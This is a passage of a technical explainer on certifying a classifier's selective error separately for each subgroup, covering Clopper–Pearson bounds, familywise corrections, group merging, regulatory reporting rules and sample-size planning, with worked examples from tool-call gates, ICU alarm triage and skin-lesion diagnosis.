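# Certifying a classifier's reliability separately for each subgroup: granularity, served traffic and sample size

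## What a certificate for each subgroup promises

Selective prediction, also called selective classification or classification with a reject option, lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low. The idea dates from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition in 1957 and 1970. Such a classifier can work as a safety gate. For example, an agent runs a tool only if the gate passes the call, or a hospital monitor silences an alarm only if the gate classifies it as false. People who run these gates often want statistical proof that the outputs they let through are reliable, and they may want it separately for every tool, policy label or patient group. This proof requires labelled examples, and splitting the same examples among more groups leaves fewer for each.

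### A gate for tool calls

In *Available Guardrails* (2026), Priye, Wang and colleagues built one such gate for Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that reads a request and writes a single function call. The requests came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use. A call counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official checker, which checks the parsed structure of the code. About 83% of the calls in the study's 753 records were correct. A logistic regression combines whatever confidence signals are available for a call into one score. If the score reaches a threshold t, the gate serves the call. Otherwise it abstains, which in a live agent would usually mean handing the decision to a person.

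Suppose that 1,000 requests arrive, that 400 of the calls score at or above t, and that 40 of those 400 are wrong. Two rates describe the gate. Its coverage, or served traffic, is the share of all requests that it answers, here 40%. Its selective error r is the probability that an output is wrong given that the gate served it, here 10%:

coverage = P(score ≥ t)

r = P(output wrong | score ≥ t)

Neither coverage nor selective error is very informative alone. A gate that always abstains has zero coverage, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that its selective error is undefined.

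Only the order in which the score ranks the outputs matters, because changing t just moves the cut-off along that ranking. The score therefore doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the usual ways of recalibrating confidence, which stretch or squeeze the scores while keeping their order, do little to improve a gate. Statistical guarantees also hold when the scores are badly scaled. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, certified an intent classifier whose confidence scores were between 0.15 and 0.65 while its accuracy was above 90%.

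### From a count of errors to an upper bound

An operator can only estimate r, by labeling a sample, counting the n outputs that the gate served and the E of them that were wrong, and computing E/n. On a small sample, a low E/n may be luck. A certificate is a stronger finding that r is at most an error limit α, made by a procedure with only a limited chance of being wrong. A precision target of 0.90 corresponds to α = 0.10.

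The standard tool for a yes-or-no outcome is the one-sided upper bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. In words, take the errors actually seen and ask how high the true error rate could be before a count that low became too improbable. "Too improbable" means a probability below a chosen failure level γ. The bound u is the rate at which the probability equals γ exactly:

P(Bin(n, u) ≤ E) = Σᵢ₌₀ᴱ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = γ

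Here Bin(n, u) is the number of errors in n independent trials that each go wrong with probability u. If every served output was wrong, the bound is 1. The gate passes when u ≤ α. Because the probability of seeing E errors or fewer falls as the error rate rises, u ≤ α exactly when P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E) ≤ γ. The operator therefore only needs to compute this one tail probability.

Suppose a hypothetical tool category has 100 served calls, with α = 0.10 and γ = 0.025. If four calls are wrong, the tail probability at a 10% error rate is 0.0237 and the bound is about 9.9%, so the category passes. If five are wrong, the bound is about 11.3% and the category fails, although its observed error rate is only half the limit.

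The confidence level of this bound is at least 1 − γ, not exactly 1 − γ as Basu describes it. Errors come in whole numbers, so the test's actual failure probability is usually below the level allowed. In the example, a gate right at the 10% limit would pass 2.37% of the time, slightly less than the allowed 2.5%.

### The promise for all units together

A certificate for each subgroup requires this test many times over. An operator starts with K declared groups, such as tools, and assigns them to J reporting units, each holding one group or several merged ones. That assignment is a partition, and granularity is how fine it is. Every unit gets its own threshold and its own certificate. Priye and colleagues write the promise for the whole set as

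P(every certified unit j has selective error rⱼ ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the familywise allowance, the largest acceptable probability that any certificate in the set is false.

The probability refers to the draw of the labelled sample. If someone repeated the exercise with fresh samples, at most a share δ of the repetitions would produce any false certificates. The guarantee does not cover whether the next tool call is right or whether units that fail the test are safe. The gate abstains for those units, which may be safe but have too few examples. A procedure that certified no units would also satisfy the guarantee, so Priye and colleagues track two further quantities. A unit's availability is its probability of passing, given its true error and number of served examples. Certified coverage is the share of all traffic that passing units serve.

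Testing each unit at the full level δ would break the promise. With four units, δ = 0.10 and true errors just above the limit in all four, independent tests could produce at least one false certificate up to 34% of the time. The usual repair is to test each unit at γ = δ/J. The argument behind it is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Each unit then has at most a δ/J chance of a false certificate, so

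P(at least one false certificate) ≤ J × δ/J = δ

and this holds however the units' results depend on one another. The price shows up in the made-up category. As the only unit, tested at 0.10, it could pass with five wrong calls in 100. As one of four units it can have four, and as one of five units only three.

All of this assumes that the operator decided what to test before looking at the results. Priye and colleagues say to fix in advance the score, the partition, the order in which the procedure will try thresholds within each unit, and the distribution that supplies the labelled sample. If an engineer instead tries fifty thresholds on the sample and keeps the one with the best record, that record is partly luck, and the threshold's error count no longer follows the binomial distribution for its true error rate. The operator therefore uses one set of labels, the planning data, to fix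 the score, the partition and the thresholds, and a separate set, the certification data of size N, only to test them. A bad plan can then greatly reduce coverage, but it cannot raise the chance of a false certificate above δ.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured what happens without such precautions. Their system decides whether to suppress alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, using a public set of 5,037 alarms of which about 71% are false. Suppressing an alarm corresponds to serving an output, and an error is a suppressed alarm that was genuine. They first chose the largest of 59 thresholds whose raw error rate on the calibration data met a 5% limit. That choice exceeded the limit on other data in 10 of 15 runs, partly because a raw rate leaves no margin for chance. A Clopper–Pearson bound adds a margin, but with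 no allowance for having searched through 59 thresholds, 3 of the 14 runs that passed still exceeded the limit. With a correction for all 59 candidates, the limit held in all 14 runs that passed. Correcting for every candidate is the alternative to a fresh sample, and it permits choosing and testing on the same data by holding each candidate to a stricter level. The 15 runs are five splits of one dataset under three random seeds, so they are far from independent, but the three methods rank as theory predicts.

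### Wrong among the served, or served and wrong

Published guarantees for gates do not all limit the same quantity. Basu controls the joint probability that a request is both served and wrong. The denominator is all requests, including those on which the gate abstained, so

joint error = coverage × selective error

The tool-call gate above made 40 errors in 1,000 requests, a joint error of 4%. At 40% coverage, its selective error was 10%. Someone who has just received an answer from the gate needs the selective error, though the joint error may well matter to someone counting harm per incoming request.

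At high coverage, joint error and selective error differ little. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, one of Basu's methods kept joint error under 10% at 94% coverage, which limits selective error to about 10.6%. On the much smaller NyayaBench v2, several methods met the same 10% limit at 18.5% coverage, where the guarantee alone would allow a selective error of 54%, although this is not an observed error rate. A gate can also meet a limit on joint error just by answering less, since joint error shrinks to zero as coverage does. Selective error does not automatically shrink with coverage, and it is the quantity that a certificate limits from here on.

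Even selective error does not measure how many genuine alarms the system silences, which a clinician would ask about. In one version of the policy that Syed and Yasaei tested, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the number of silenced genuine alarms from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, pooled over the repeated runs. The number rose more than sixfold, although the limit only doubled, because the looser policy suppressed many more alarms overall.

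### Why one certificate for the whole gate may not be enough

A gate's overall selective error is the average of its groups' selective errors, weighted by their shares of served traffic. A group with a small share can therefore have a very high error without changing the average much.

The alarm data contain an example of this. Most recordings include heart-rhythm traces and a pulse signal, but about 6% have no usable pulse signal. For policies that had passed at the 5% limit, Syed and Yasaei split the suppressed alarms by which signals were present. Among recordings without a usable pulse signal, 16 of 213 suppressed alarms (7.5%) were genuine, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) among recordings with every channel present. The overall rate stayed within the limit every time. At these proportions, it would have exceeded the limit only if more than roughly 64% of the suppressed alarms in recordings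 without a usable pulse signal had been genuine.

These counts combine results from three random seeds, and the same alarms recur across seeds, so the observations are not independent and a standard significance test would overstate the evidence. The group without a pulse signal exceeded the 5% limit in two of the three seeds, and the interval for the worst seed ran from 3.8% to 18.1%, which includes values within the limit. Although the data are thin, the group did worse than the complete recordings in all three seeds, at both the 5% and 10% limits. Syed and Yasaei stress that no guarantee failed, because the certificate covered only the average.

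Two other 2026 papers also report subgroups that fell short under a single overall guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single guarantee for a question-answering gate left at least one group over its own error limit in 47% of resampled trials. Those trials also included a moderate change in the mix of groups, so the 47% reflects shifting traffic as well as averaging. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. Its guarantee instead concerns coverage, which is how often the model's predicted range contains the true value. Overall coverage held at the advertised level, but the highest-risk subgroup fell short in 57 of the 68 combinations of subgroup, model and error level. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for subgroups based on clinical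 risk and zero for those based on sex, age, education or race, so an audit by demographic group alone would have missed most of it.

### Abstention can widen the gaps between groups

Abstention can raise a classifier's average accuracy without helping its least accurate group, even though a gate might be expected to abstain most often where the model is least accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Average accuracy rose on all five as the gate abstained more. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75%, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour from photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell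 as the gate abstained more.

Confident mistakes explain this. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the work gives the example of chest X-rays, where a model meant to detect fluid around the lungs can instead learn to detect the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The model then misses untreated patients, who are the most important to detect, and can do so with high confidence, so a confidence threshold does not catch the errors. Jones and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of confidence distributions, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if the model was right at least half the time in that group before abstaining, and lowers it otherwise. Training the model to perform about equally well on every group removed much of the problem, but that requires group labels during training.

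When a gate fails a global test, raising the threshold until the average passes makes the served answers worse in a group like the one in CelebA.

Later papers mostly repeat the warning. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier studies for it, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, which hides gaps between finer ones. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) provides a new measurement. On an income prediction task, abstention based on uncertainty improved overall performance, but the rates of missed positives for white men and black women differed by 0.4. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness cut the range to 0.2. The effect has therefore appeared again on tabular data, with a partial remedy, and "can widen" remains the right strength for the claim.

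Basu recommends one overall guarantee, plus monitoring of each intent (the kind of request a user makes) without formal proof. Basu grants that an aggregate guarantee may hide weak intents, but found that only one of eight intents on MASSIVE could get its own guarantee.

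## Deciding which subgroups need their own certificate

On MASSIVE, Basu could give only one intent in eight its own guarantee, so an operator has to choose which groups get a separate certificate. The number of candidate groups grows quickly. Seven categories of race and ethnicity and two of sex make 14 groups, and adding four age bands makes 56. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, point out that a guarantee for every combination of attributes soon leaves too few examples in each group to be informative. They study prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels meant to contain the true one, but dividing a gate's labelled sample among more groups also leaves fewer examples in each.

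As with thresholds, the operator has to choose the groups before seeing any certification labels.

### What the gate knows when it acts

Each reporting unit has its own threshold, so an input's unit must be known before the gate can determine whether to answer. Units can be defined by the tool a call would run, the model's predicted label, a patient attribute already on record, or the lack of a usable pulse signal in an alarm recording. A patient's true diagnosis is unsuitable because it may emerge only after a biopsy or months of follow-up.

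In the skin-lesion gate that Priye and colleagues tested, each group is a predicted class. A certificate for the melanoma unit therefore covers images that the model calls melanoma, which is a different claim from one about patients who have melanoma. Suppose a hypothetical gate serves 1,000 images, of which 100 show melanoma:

| | Model predicts melanoma | Model predicts benign | Error rate by true diagnosis |
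|---|---|---|---|
| Truly melanoma | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Truly benign | 5 | 895 | 0.6% |
| Error rate by predicted label | 7.7% | 4.3% | |

Both predicted-label units are within a 10% limit, and with enough data both could pass. The model still misses 40% of the melanomas.

An operator can audit the melanoma patients afterwards by computing the same Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate of served outputs whose true diagnosis turned out to be melanoma. But if the bound is too high, the operator cannot set a threshold for those patients alone. The operator could retrain the model or raise the threshold for everything it calls benign, though a higher threshold would also make the gate abstain on many harmless lesions.

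Prediction sets are more flexible here than a gate that serves one answer or none. Zhou and Sesia describe label-conditional coverage, an established guarantee that holds separately for each true label. The method achieves this by applying a separate standard to each candidate label and listing every label that passes, which such a gate cannot do.

The definition of an error also affects what a unit's certificate means. Priye and colleagues group comments by predicted kind of toxicity in their comment-moderation gate, but they count a block as correct if the comment was toxic in any way. A certificate for predicted threats, for example, would mean only that the blocked comments are mostly toxic, not that they are mostly threats.

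### What a merged certificate claims

If a group is too small to certify, the operator can merge it with another. The certificate then limits the average error of the two. Take one group that makes up 15% of traffic, all of it served, with a selective error of 5%, and a second that makes up 5% of traffic, also all served, with a selective error of 12%. Together they have an error of

(0.15 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.12) / (0.15 + 0.05) = 6.75%

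The merged unit comfortably meets a 10% error limit, so its certificate is true, but the small group exceeds that limit, with nearly one in eight answers wrong. The small group's error could rise to 25% before the merged unit reached its limit.

A merged certificate implies a loose limit on the selective error of each group inside it. If a group supplies a share w of the unit's served traffic, its selective error cannot exceed α/w, because any higher error would by itself push the unit over α. The small group above supplies a quarter of its unit's served traffic, so the 10% certificate implies only that its error is at most 40%. If two groups supplied equal shares, the limit for each would be 20%.

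Separate certificates are stronger than a merged one, because if every group's error rate is within 10%, so is the error rate of any mixture of them. A merged certificate depends on the mix. In the example, the unit's error rate would exceed 10% if the small group grew from 25% to more than about 71% of the unit's served traffic, even with both groups' error rates unchanged.

The merged unit also has only one threshold, so making it stricter for the small group makes it stricter for the large group too. If the small group had its own threshold, the gate could abstain more often in that group until its error fell below 10%, provided the score ranks the group's outputs well.

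Merging groups has little downside when their error rates are similar and their errors do similar harm. But a group with too few examples to certify usually also has too few for a good estimate of its error rate, so the operator often can't tell whether the merge is harmless.

### Boundaries to fix in advance

Algorithms can propose merges that certify more traffic, but they use only error rates and traffic shares, not what each group represents. Such an algorithm would treat two tools with 4% error as interchangeable even if one reads a calendar and the other sends payments. Priye and colleagues therefore recommend that operators either keep the boundaries of named, legally defined or fairness-sensitive groups fixed, or declare a hierarchy of permitted merges in advance. For example, an operator might allow merges among tools that only read data but forbid merging them with tools that spend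 money.

Differences in how much harm errors cause can rule out merging subgroups, even where no law does. A merged unit has a single error limit, so an operator who wants a limit of 1% for payments and 10% for calendar look-ups needs a separate unit for each. In skin cancer diagnosis, a false "melanoma" may lead to an unnecessary biopsy and a false "benign" to an untreated cancer, which is a reason to keep the two predicted labels in separate units.

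Errors may be concentrated in subgroups that familiar categories such as race and sex don't isolate. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, illustrate this with a classifier that does badly on white women and black men and well on white men and black women. Splitting the data by race alone or by sex alone puts equal numbers of hard and easy cases in each half, so the problem shows up only when the data is split by both.

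One response is to search for the affected groups instead of protecting every combination. Zhou and Sesia's method finds the worst-served group under each attribute, then protects the attribute with the worst result if a test suggests that the shortfall is more than chance. The guarantee then covers the groups defined by that attribute, and they acknowledge that it cannot cover all sensitive groups. Xu and colleagues search more complicated combinations but set a minimum group size, because measured coverage can be further from true coverage in smaller groups.

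Both methods produce prediction sets, so their guarantees don't carry over to a gate, but an operator could still use their search. The operator could look for badly served groups in the planning data, commit to them as reporting units, and then test them on the separate certification data. If a group turned out not to be badly served, the operator would only have wasted a unit and part of the error allowance.

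### What current rules require

Some boundaries come from regulation. Annex IV of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, lists what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain. Point 3 includes the "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends the system to be used. Point 2(g) adds the metrics for accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, along with test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

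The annex requires measurement and documentation, but it sets no error limit, confidence level or minimum sample size for a group. An accuracy of 96% could come from 25 patients or from 2,500. With 95% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate is about 17.6% in the first case and 4.7% in the second.

New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific about groups. It bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to compute the share selected in each category of sex, of race and ethnicity, and of the two combined. Dividing each share by that of the most selected category gives the impact ratio. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead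 uses the share of each category scoring above the median. Neither calculation uses whether the tool was right about anyone, so an impact ratio measures differences in outcome but does not measure selective error.

Under the rule, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact-ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still include the reason, the number of applicants and the category's selection or scoring rate. A category's share of the data is a poor guide to how much evidence there is about it, as the rule's own examples show. In one, with 2,571 applicants of known sex and race, the 32 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women are 1.2% of the data, so an auditor could exclude them. In the other, with 168 applicants, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men are 2.4%, so an auditor must include them. Three of those four men scored above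 the median, for an impact ratio of 1.00, but the ratio would have been 0.67 if only two had.

The city doesn't require a guarantee either. In its official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection writes that it has set no specific requirement for statistical significance, and that the law requires no particular action in response to an audit's results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The measurement itself may not always happen as intended. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

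Under the same official answers, auditors may not guess missing demographic data. They must instead report how many people have an unknown category, and the larger worked example has 250 of them. A gate with thresholds for each demographic group would likewise need a unit for people whose attribute is not on record. A requirement to report on protected groups does not settle whether an operator may lawfully apply different thresholds to them.

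In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 make it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). They also prohibit using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. The requirements the article describes don't include an error limit for each group or a statistical certificate.

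An operator under the EU or New York rules may therefore have to report figures for groups it cannot certify. The report can list those groups with their sample sizes while the certificates cover broader groups, as long as the operator doesn't present a certificate for a merged group as a finding about each group within it.

### What fixed boundaries cost on HWU64

Priye and colleagues measured how much coverage an operator loses by keeping reporting units within meaningful boundaries. They used HWU64, a public set of requests to a digital assistant. Its 64 intents belong to 18 named scenarios, such as weather and email. They trained ten classifiers, five based on the language model DeBERTa and five on the smaller DistilRoBERTa, and set a precision target of 0.90 with a familywise allowance of 0.10. The groups were predicted intents, so they were available when the gate acted. They compared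 reporting units that could combine intents from different scenarios with units restricted to a single scenario.

| Model | Units J | Coverage lost to the boundaries | Coverage within the boundaries | Scenarios served, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 21 | 0.246 | 0.325–0.392 | 5.26–5.48 |
| DeBERTa | 34 | 0.167 | 0.174–0.352 | 3.52–4.58 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 21 | 0.229 | 0.224–0.284 | 3.88–4.16 |
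| DistilRoBERTa | 34 | 0.225 | 0.086–0.260 | 1.94–3.64 |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average among four ways of drawing the partition within the boundaries. The ranges come from a separate replay of the same ten models, so adding them to the losses would only roughly estimate coverage without boundaries.

A loss of 0.246 means that the gate answered about 25 fewer requests in every 100. All ten models lost coverage at both settings of J, probably because 18 scenarios that cannot mix need at least 18 units. At J = 21, only three units remain for splitting the larger scenarios, and even a scenario with few examples needs its own unit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries, because the constrained version also ordered the intents differently before dividing them. Priye and colleagues note that the unconstrained result is not a proven upper bound for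 the constrained problem.

The last column is more worrying for anyone who needs the gate to work across all its functions. On average, fewer than six of the 18 scenarios had any certified unit, even though a scenario counted if just one of its units passed. The gate abstained on every request in the other 12 or more. Model quality is part of the reason. The DistilRoBERTa classifiers were right on only about 75% of in-scope test requests, so a 90% precision target would require a lot of abstention under any partition.

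Going from 21 to 34 units reduced the number of scenarios served under all four ways of drawing the partition. The extra units split each scenario's examples further and lowered the failure level for every test from 0.10/21 to 0.10/34.

### Most traffic, one particular group, or every group

A partition that serves more traffic can reach fewer scenarios. On DeBERTa with 21 units, the support-balanced partition, which gives units similar numbers of examples, served 32.5% of traffic and reached 5.46 scenarios on average, while another partition served 39.2% and reached 5.32. The difference in scenarios is tiny, but an operator who chose by that count alone would have served less traffic.

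Priye and colleagues distinguish three goals that an operator might have. If unit j would serve a share qⱼ of all traffic and has availability πⱼ, they are:

- to serve the most traffic, which means maximising expected certified coverage, the sum of qⱼ × πⱼ over all units
- to serve a particular group, which means raising that unit's own πⱼ
- to certify every group, which means raising the probability that all J units pass together

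Suppose three hypothetical units would serve 60%, 30% and 5% of traffic, with availabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30. The operator could keep them separate or merge the smallest with the middle one, giving a unit that serves 35% of traffic and passes 92% of the time. If units pass or fail independently, the two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Expected certified coverage | Chance that the small group gets its own certificate | Chance that all units pass |
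|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate units | 87.9% | 30% | 26.7% |
| Small group merged | 91.6% | 0% | 91.1% |

The merge improves the first and last figures and eliminates the middle one. That may be a good trade if the small group is a rarely used search tool, but if it is a hospital's children's ward, the operator has given up the certificate it wanted most. The last column also shows why a count of passing units is misleading when plans use different units, since a planner can improve it just by making the units coarser. Priye and colleagues avoid this by comparing partitions with the same J.

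Certifying every group is the most demanding goal. If 18 groups each have a 95% chance of passing, independently of one another, all 18 will pass only about 40% of the time. To raise that to 90%, each group would need a 99.4% chance.

Priye and colleagues' planner is designed to maximize served traffic, and a group with 1% of traffic can add at most one percentage point to that total. An operator who needs a small group certified therefore has to keep it as its own unit, regardless of the planner's output, and collect enough labelled examples from it.

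## Calculating how much evidence each subgroup needs

An operator who keeps a small group as its own unit needs to know how many labelled examples will be enough, preferably before paying for the labels. The binomial distribution gives the exact chance that the unit passes its test, given the error limit α, the test's failure level γ, the number n of served examples and an assumed true selective error r. Of these, only r requires labels. The operator can estimate n by running the gate on unlabelled inputs and counting how many it accepts.

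### From the pass rule to the chance of passing

Write F_Bin(k; n, p) for the probability of at most k errors in n independent trials that each go wrong with probability p. A unit with E errors passes when F_Bin(E; n, α) ≤ γ. This tail probability grows with the number of errors, so if four errors pass, then three, two, one and zero pass as well. The test therefore comes down to a single cut-off, the largest error count that passes:

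e* = the largest k for which F_Bin(k; n, α) ≤ γ

If even zero errors would fail, e* is set to −1 and the unit has no way to pass.

The number of errors that actually turn up depends on the unit's true error rate r, not on the limit α. It follows the distribution Bin(n, r), so the unit's availability is

π(n, r) = P(E ≤ e*) = F_Bin(e*; n, r)

The calculation uses the same binomial tail twice, first at α to find the cut-off and then at r to find the chance of staying within it.

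Priye and colleagues prove that this is exact. The only delicate step is the link between the Clopper–Pearson bound u and the tail probability. When they differentiate F_Bin(E; n, p) with respect to p, nearly all the terms cancel and leave

−n C(n−1, E) pᴱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᴱ

which is negative. The tail probability therefore falls steadily as the error rate rises and equals γ at exactly one point, the bound u, which is why the pass rule needs only the tail at α. None of this statistics is new, and Priye and colleagues claim only its use for planning. They also compared the formula with 10,000 simulated tests in each of 432 settings, and the predicted and simulated pass rates differed by 0.00067 on average.

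For the hypothetical tool category with 100 served calls, α = 0.10 and γ = 0.025, e* is 4. If the category's true error rate is 2%, it passes 95% of the time. If the rate is 5%, half the limit, it passes only 44% of the time.

### The minimum with no errors at all

Even a unit that never makes a mistake needs some minimum number of examples. Zero errors pass only if (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ γ, which gives

n ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − α)

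| Error limit α | Minimum n at γ = 0.05 | Minimum n at γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |

The right-hand column uses a level of 0.001, which is what each of 50 units gets when they split a familywise allowance of 0.05 equally. A unit with fewer served examples than the number in the table cannot pass, however good the classifier is.

The minimum is roughly proportional to 1/α, so a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many examples. The failure level has a much weaker effect because the minimum depends only on its logarithm. At a 10% limit, doubling the number of units adds only six or seven examples to each unit's minimum.

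Collecting only the minimum would be a mistake. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 29 served examples will contain no errors only 23% of the time, and a sample of 66 only 3% of the time.

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested a family of 23 rules for deciding which of a language model's answers to serve. Fewer runs produced a certificate as the limit tightened: half of the 20 repeated runs did at 1.5%, a quarter at 1%, and none at 0.5%. The tests shared an allowance of 0.05. With that split 23 ways, a rule needs at least 406, 611 and 1,224 served answers at those respective limits, even if it makes no errors.

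### The margin matters more than the number of units

To find what a realistic unit needs, Priye and colleagues fixed availability at 80% and solved for n, with α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05. The last column below multiplies their figures by the number of units, assuming equal traffic across units.

| Units J | True error r | Served examples per unit | Served examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
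| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Certifying 500 units instead of one multiplies the sample size each unit needs by about 3.4. With 50 units, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% multiplies it by about 30. Both error rates are below the operator's 10% limit, but distinguishing 9% from 10% requires a very large sample.

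A standard approximation, which replaces the binomial with a normal distribution, helps to explain the difference:

n ≈ [z_γ √(α(1 − α)) + z_π √(r(1 − r))]² / (α − r)²

Here z_γ is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a tail of size γ, and z_π is 0.84 for 80% availability. The number of units affects only z_γ, which rises from 1.64 for one unit to 3.72 for 500. The margin α − r is squared in the denominator, so cutting it from five percentage points to one multiplies n by 25, before counting any other change. The approximation gives 493 and about 13,600, where the exact answers are 450 and 13,407. This is close enough for a first estimate of n, though at 500 units the approximation is about 12% too high.

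The final column of the table shows that fine granularity still requires many examples. Fifty units would need 8,950 served examples even if each were tested at the full 0.05, because each unit needs its own 179. Correcting for making 50 claims at once raises the total to 22,500. Most of the increase from 179 comes from having more units, and the correction adds a further factor of 2.5.

With a fixed labelling budget, reducing r therefore often helps more than trimming a few units. A better classifier can reduce r, as can a stricter threshold if the score ranks outputs well. But if r is at or above α, the chance of passing never exceeds γ, and extra labels only make failure more likely.

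An operator can sometimes rule out a target before comparing confidence scores. If a model is right on a share p of all inputs and the gate answers a share c, the gate's accuracy on the inputs it answers cannot exceed p/c, because it cannot serve more correct answers than the model produced. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to language models that rank possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. Eight small open models put the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. If a gate answered 10% of those cases, even a perfect ranking of cases by confidence would leave a selective error of at least 54%. More accurate models passed the same check, so the obstacle was the small models' accuracy rather than the rarity of the diseases itself.

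### Four units sharing 2,000 labels

Suppose an operator has N = 2,000 certification examples and four units with 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of traffic. The gate serves everything, each unit has a true error of 5%, the limit is 10%, and the familywise allowance of 0.05 gives each unit γ = 0.0125. If the sample divides exactly in proportion to traffic, the formula gives:

| Share of traffic | Served examples | Errors expected | Errors allowed (e*) | Availability |
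|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 78 | over 0.999 |
| 30% | 600 | 30 | 43 | 0.992 |
| 15% | 300 | 15 | 18 | 0.825 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 3 | 0.258 |

All four units are equally safe, but the observed error rate they need to pass the test varies widely. The largest can pass with a rate as high as 7.8%, while the smallest needs 3% or less, which is below its true error rate. The smallest therefore passes only when its sample happens to contain fewer errors than its true rate predicts, which occurs about one time in four.

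The expected certified coverage is

0.50 × 1.000 + 0.30 × 0.992 + 0.15 × 0.825 + 0.05 × 0.258 ≈ 0.93

The chance that all four units pass, however, is only about 21%.

The 287 examples in the five-unit row above would be enough to give the smallest unit 80% availability, since that row uses a slightly stricter failure level of 0.01. A random sample of all traffic would need about 5,740 examples to include that many from the unit, nearly three times the present budget. Merging the unit with another or giving it a larger share of δ might also help, but merging weakens the claim and a larger share leaves less δ for the other units.

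A stricter threshold is another option. Suppose the 20 least confident of the 100 outputs contain most of the errors, and dropping them lowers the true error from 5% to 2%. The unit now has only 80 served examples and is allowed only two errors, yet its availability rises from 26% to 78%. Its expected contribution to certified coverage rises from about 1.3% of all traffic to 3.1%, although the gate now abstains on a fifth of the unit's inputs. If the score ranked outputs at random, the same cut would lower n without changing r. Priye and colleagues' planner uses the planning data to make this comparison for every threshold on a grid and chooses the one with the highest product of traffic share and availability.

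The calculation so far assumes the number of served examples is known, but in a random sample it varies. The smallest unit would usually get between 80 and 120 examples, not exactly 100. Its availability doesn't rise smoothly over that range, because e* can only increase in whole steps. With 93 examples, the unit is allowed two errors and has a 15% chance of passing. With 94, it is allowed three errors and has a 30% chance. Averaged over the likely counts, availability is still about a quarter, so assuming exactly 100 examples makes little difference here.

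It can do more harm near the zero-error minimum, as Priye and colleagues show with a small case. A gate that never errs serves half of all traffic, the certification sample has 58 examples, and the unit needs 29 served examples to pass. The expected number served is exactly 29, so the simple calculation predicts certain success and a certified coverage of 0.50. In fact the sample contains at least 29 served examples only about 55% of the time, and the true expected coverage is 0.276. The remedy is to average the availability over every possible count m:

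expected certified coverage = q × Σₘ P(Bin(N, q) = m) × π(m, r)

where q is the share of traffic that the unit would serve. Planning for a few more examples than the bare minimum also avoids most of the problem.

### No errors among 42 carcinomas

Even a record with no errors can prove little, as a medical example shows. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested policies that use a skin-lesion classifier to choose between actions such as routine follow-up, biopsy and urgent referral. They counted a serious error when a policy sent a melanoma or a squamous-cell carcinoma to routine follow-up. They limit the share of true cases of a disease that get the wrong action. This rate isn't a selective error, and its groups depend on diagnoses known only afterwards. The binomial arithmetic is the same, except that n counts true cases instead of served outputs.

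Their safety sample contained 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, and the policy made no serious errors on them. With zero errors the Clopper–Pearson bound has a simple form:

u = 1 − γ^(1/n)

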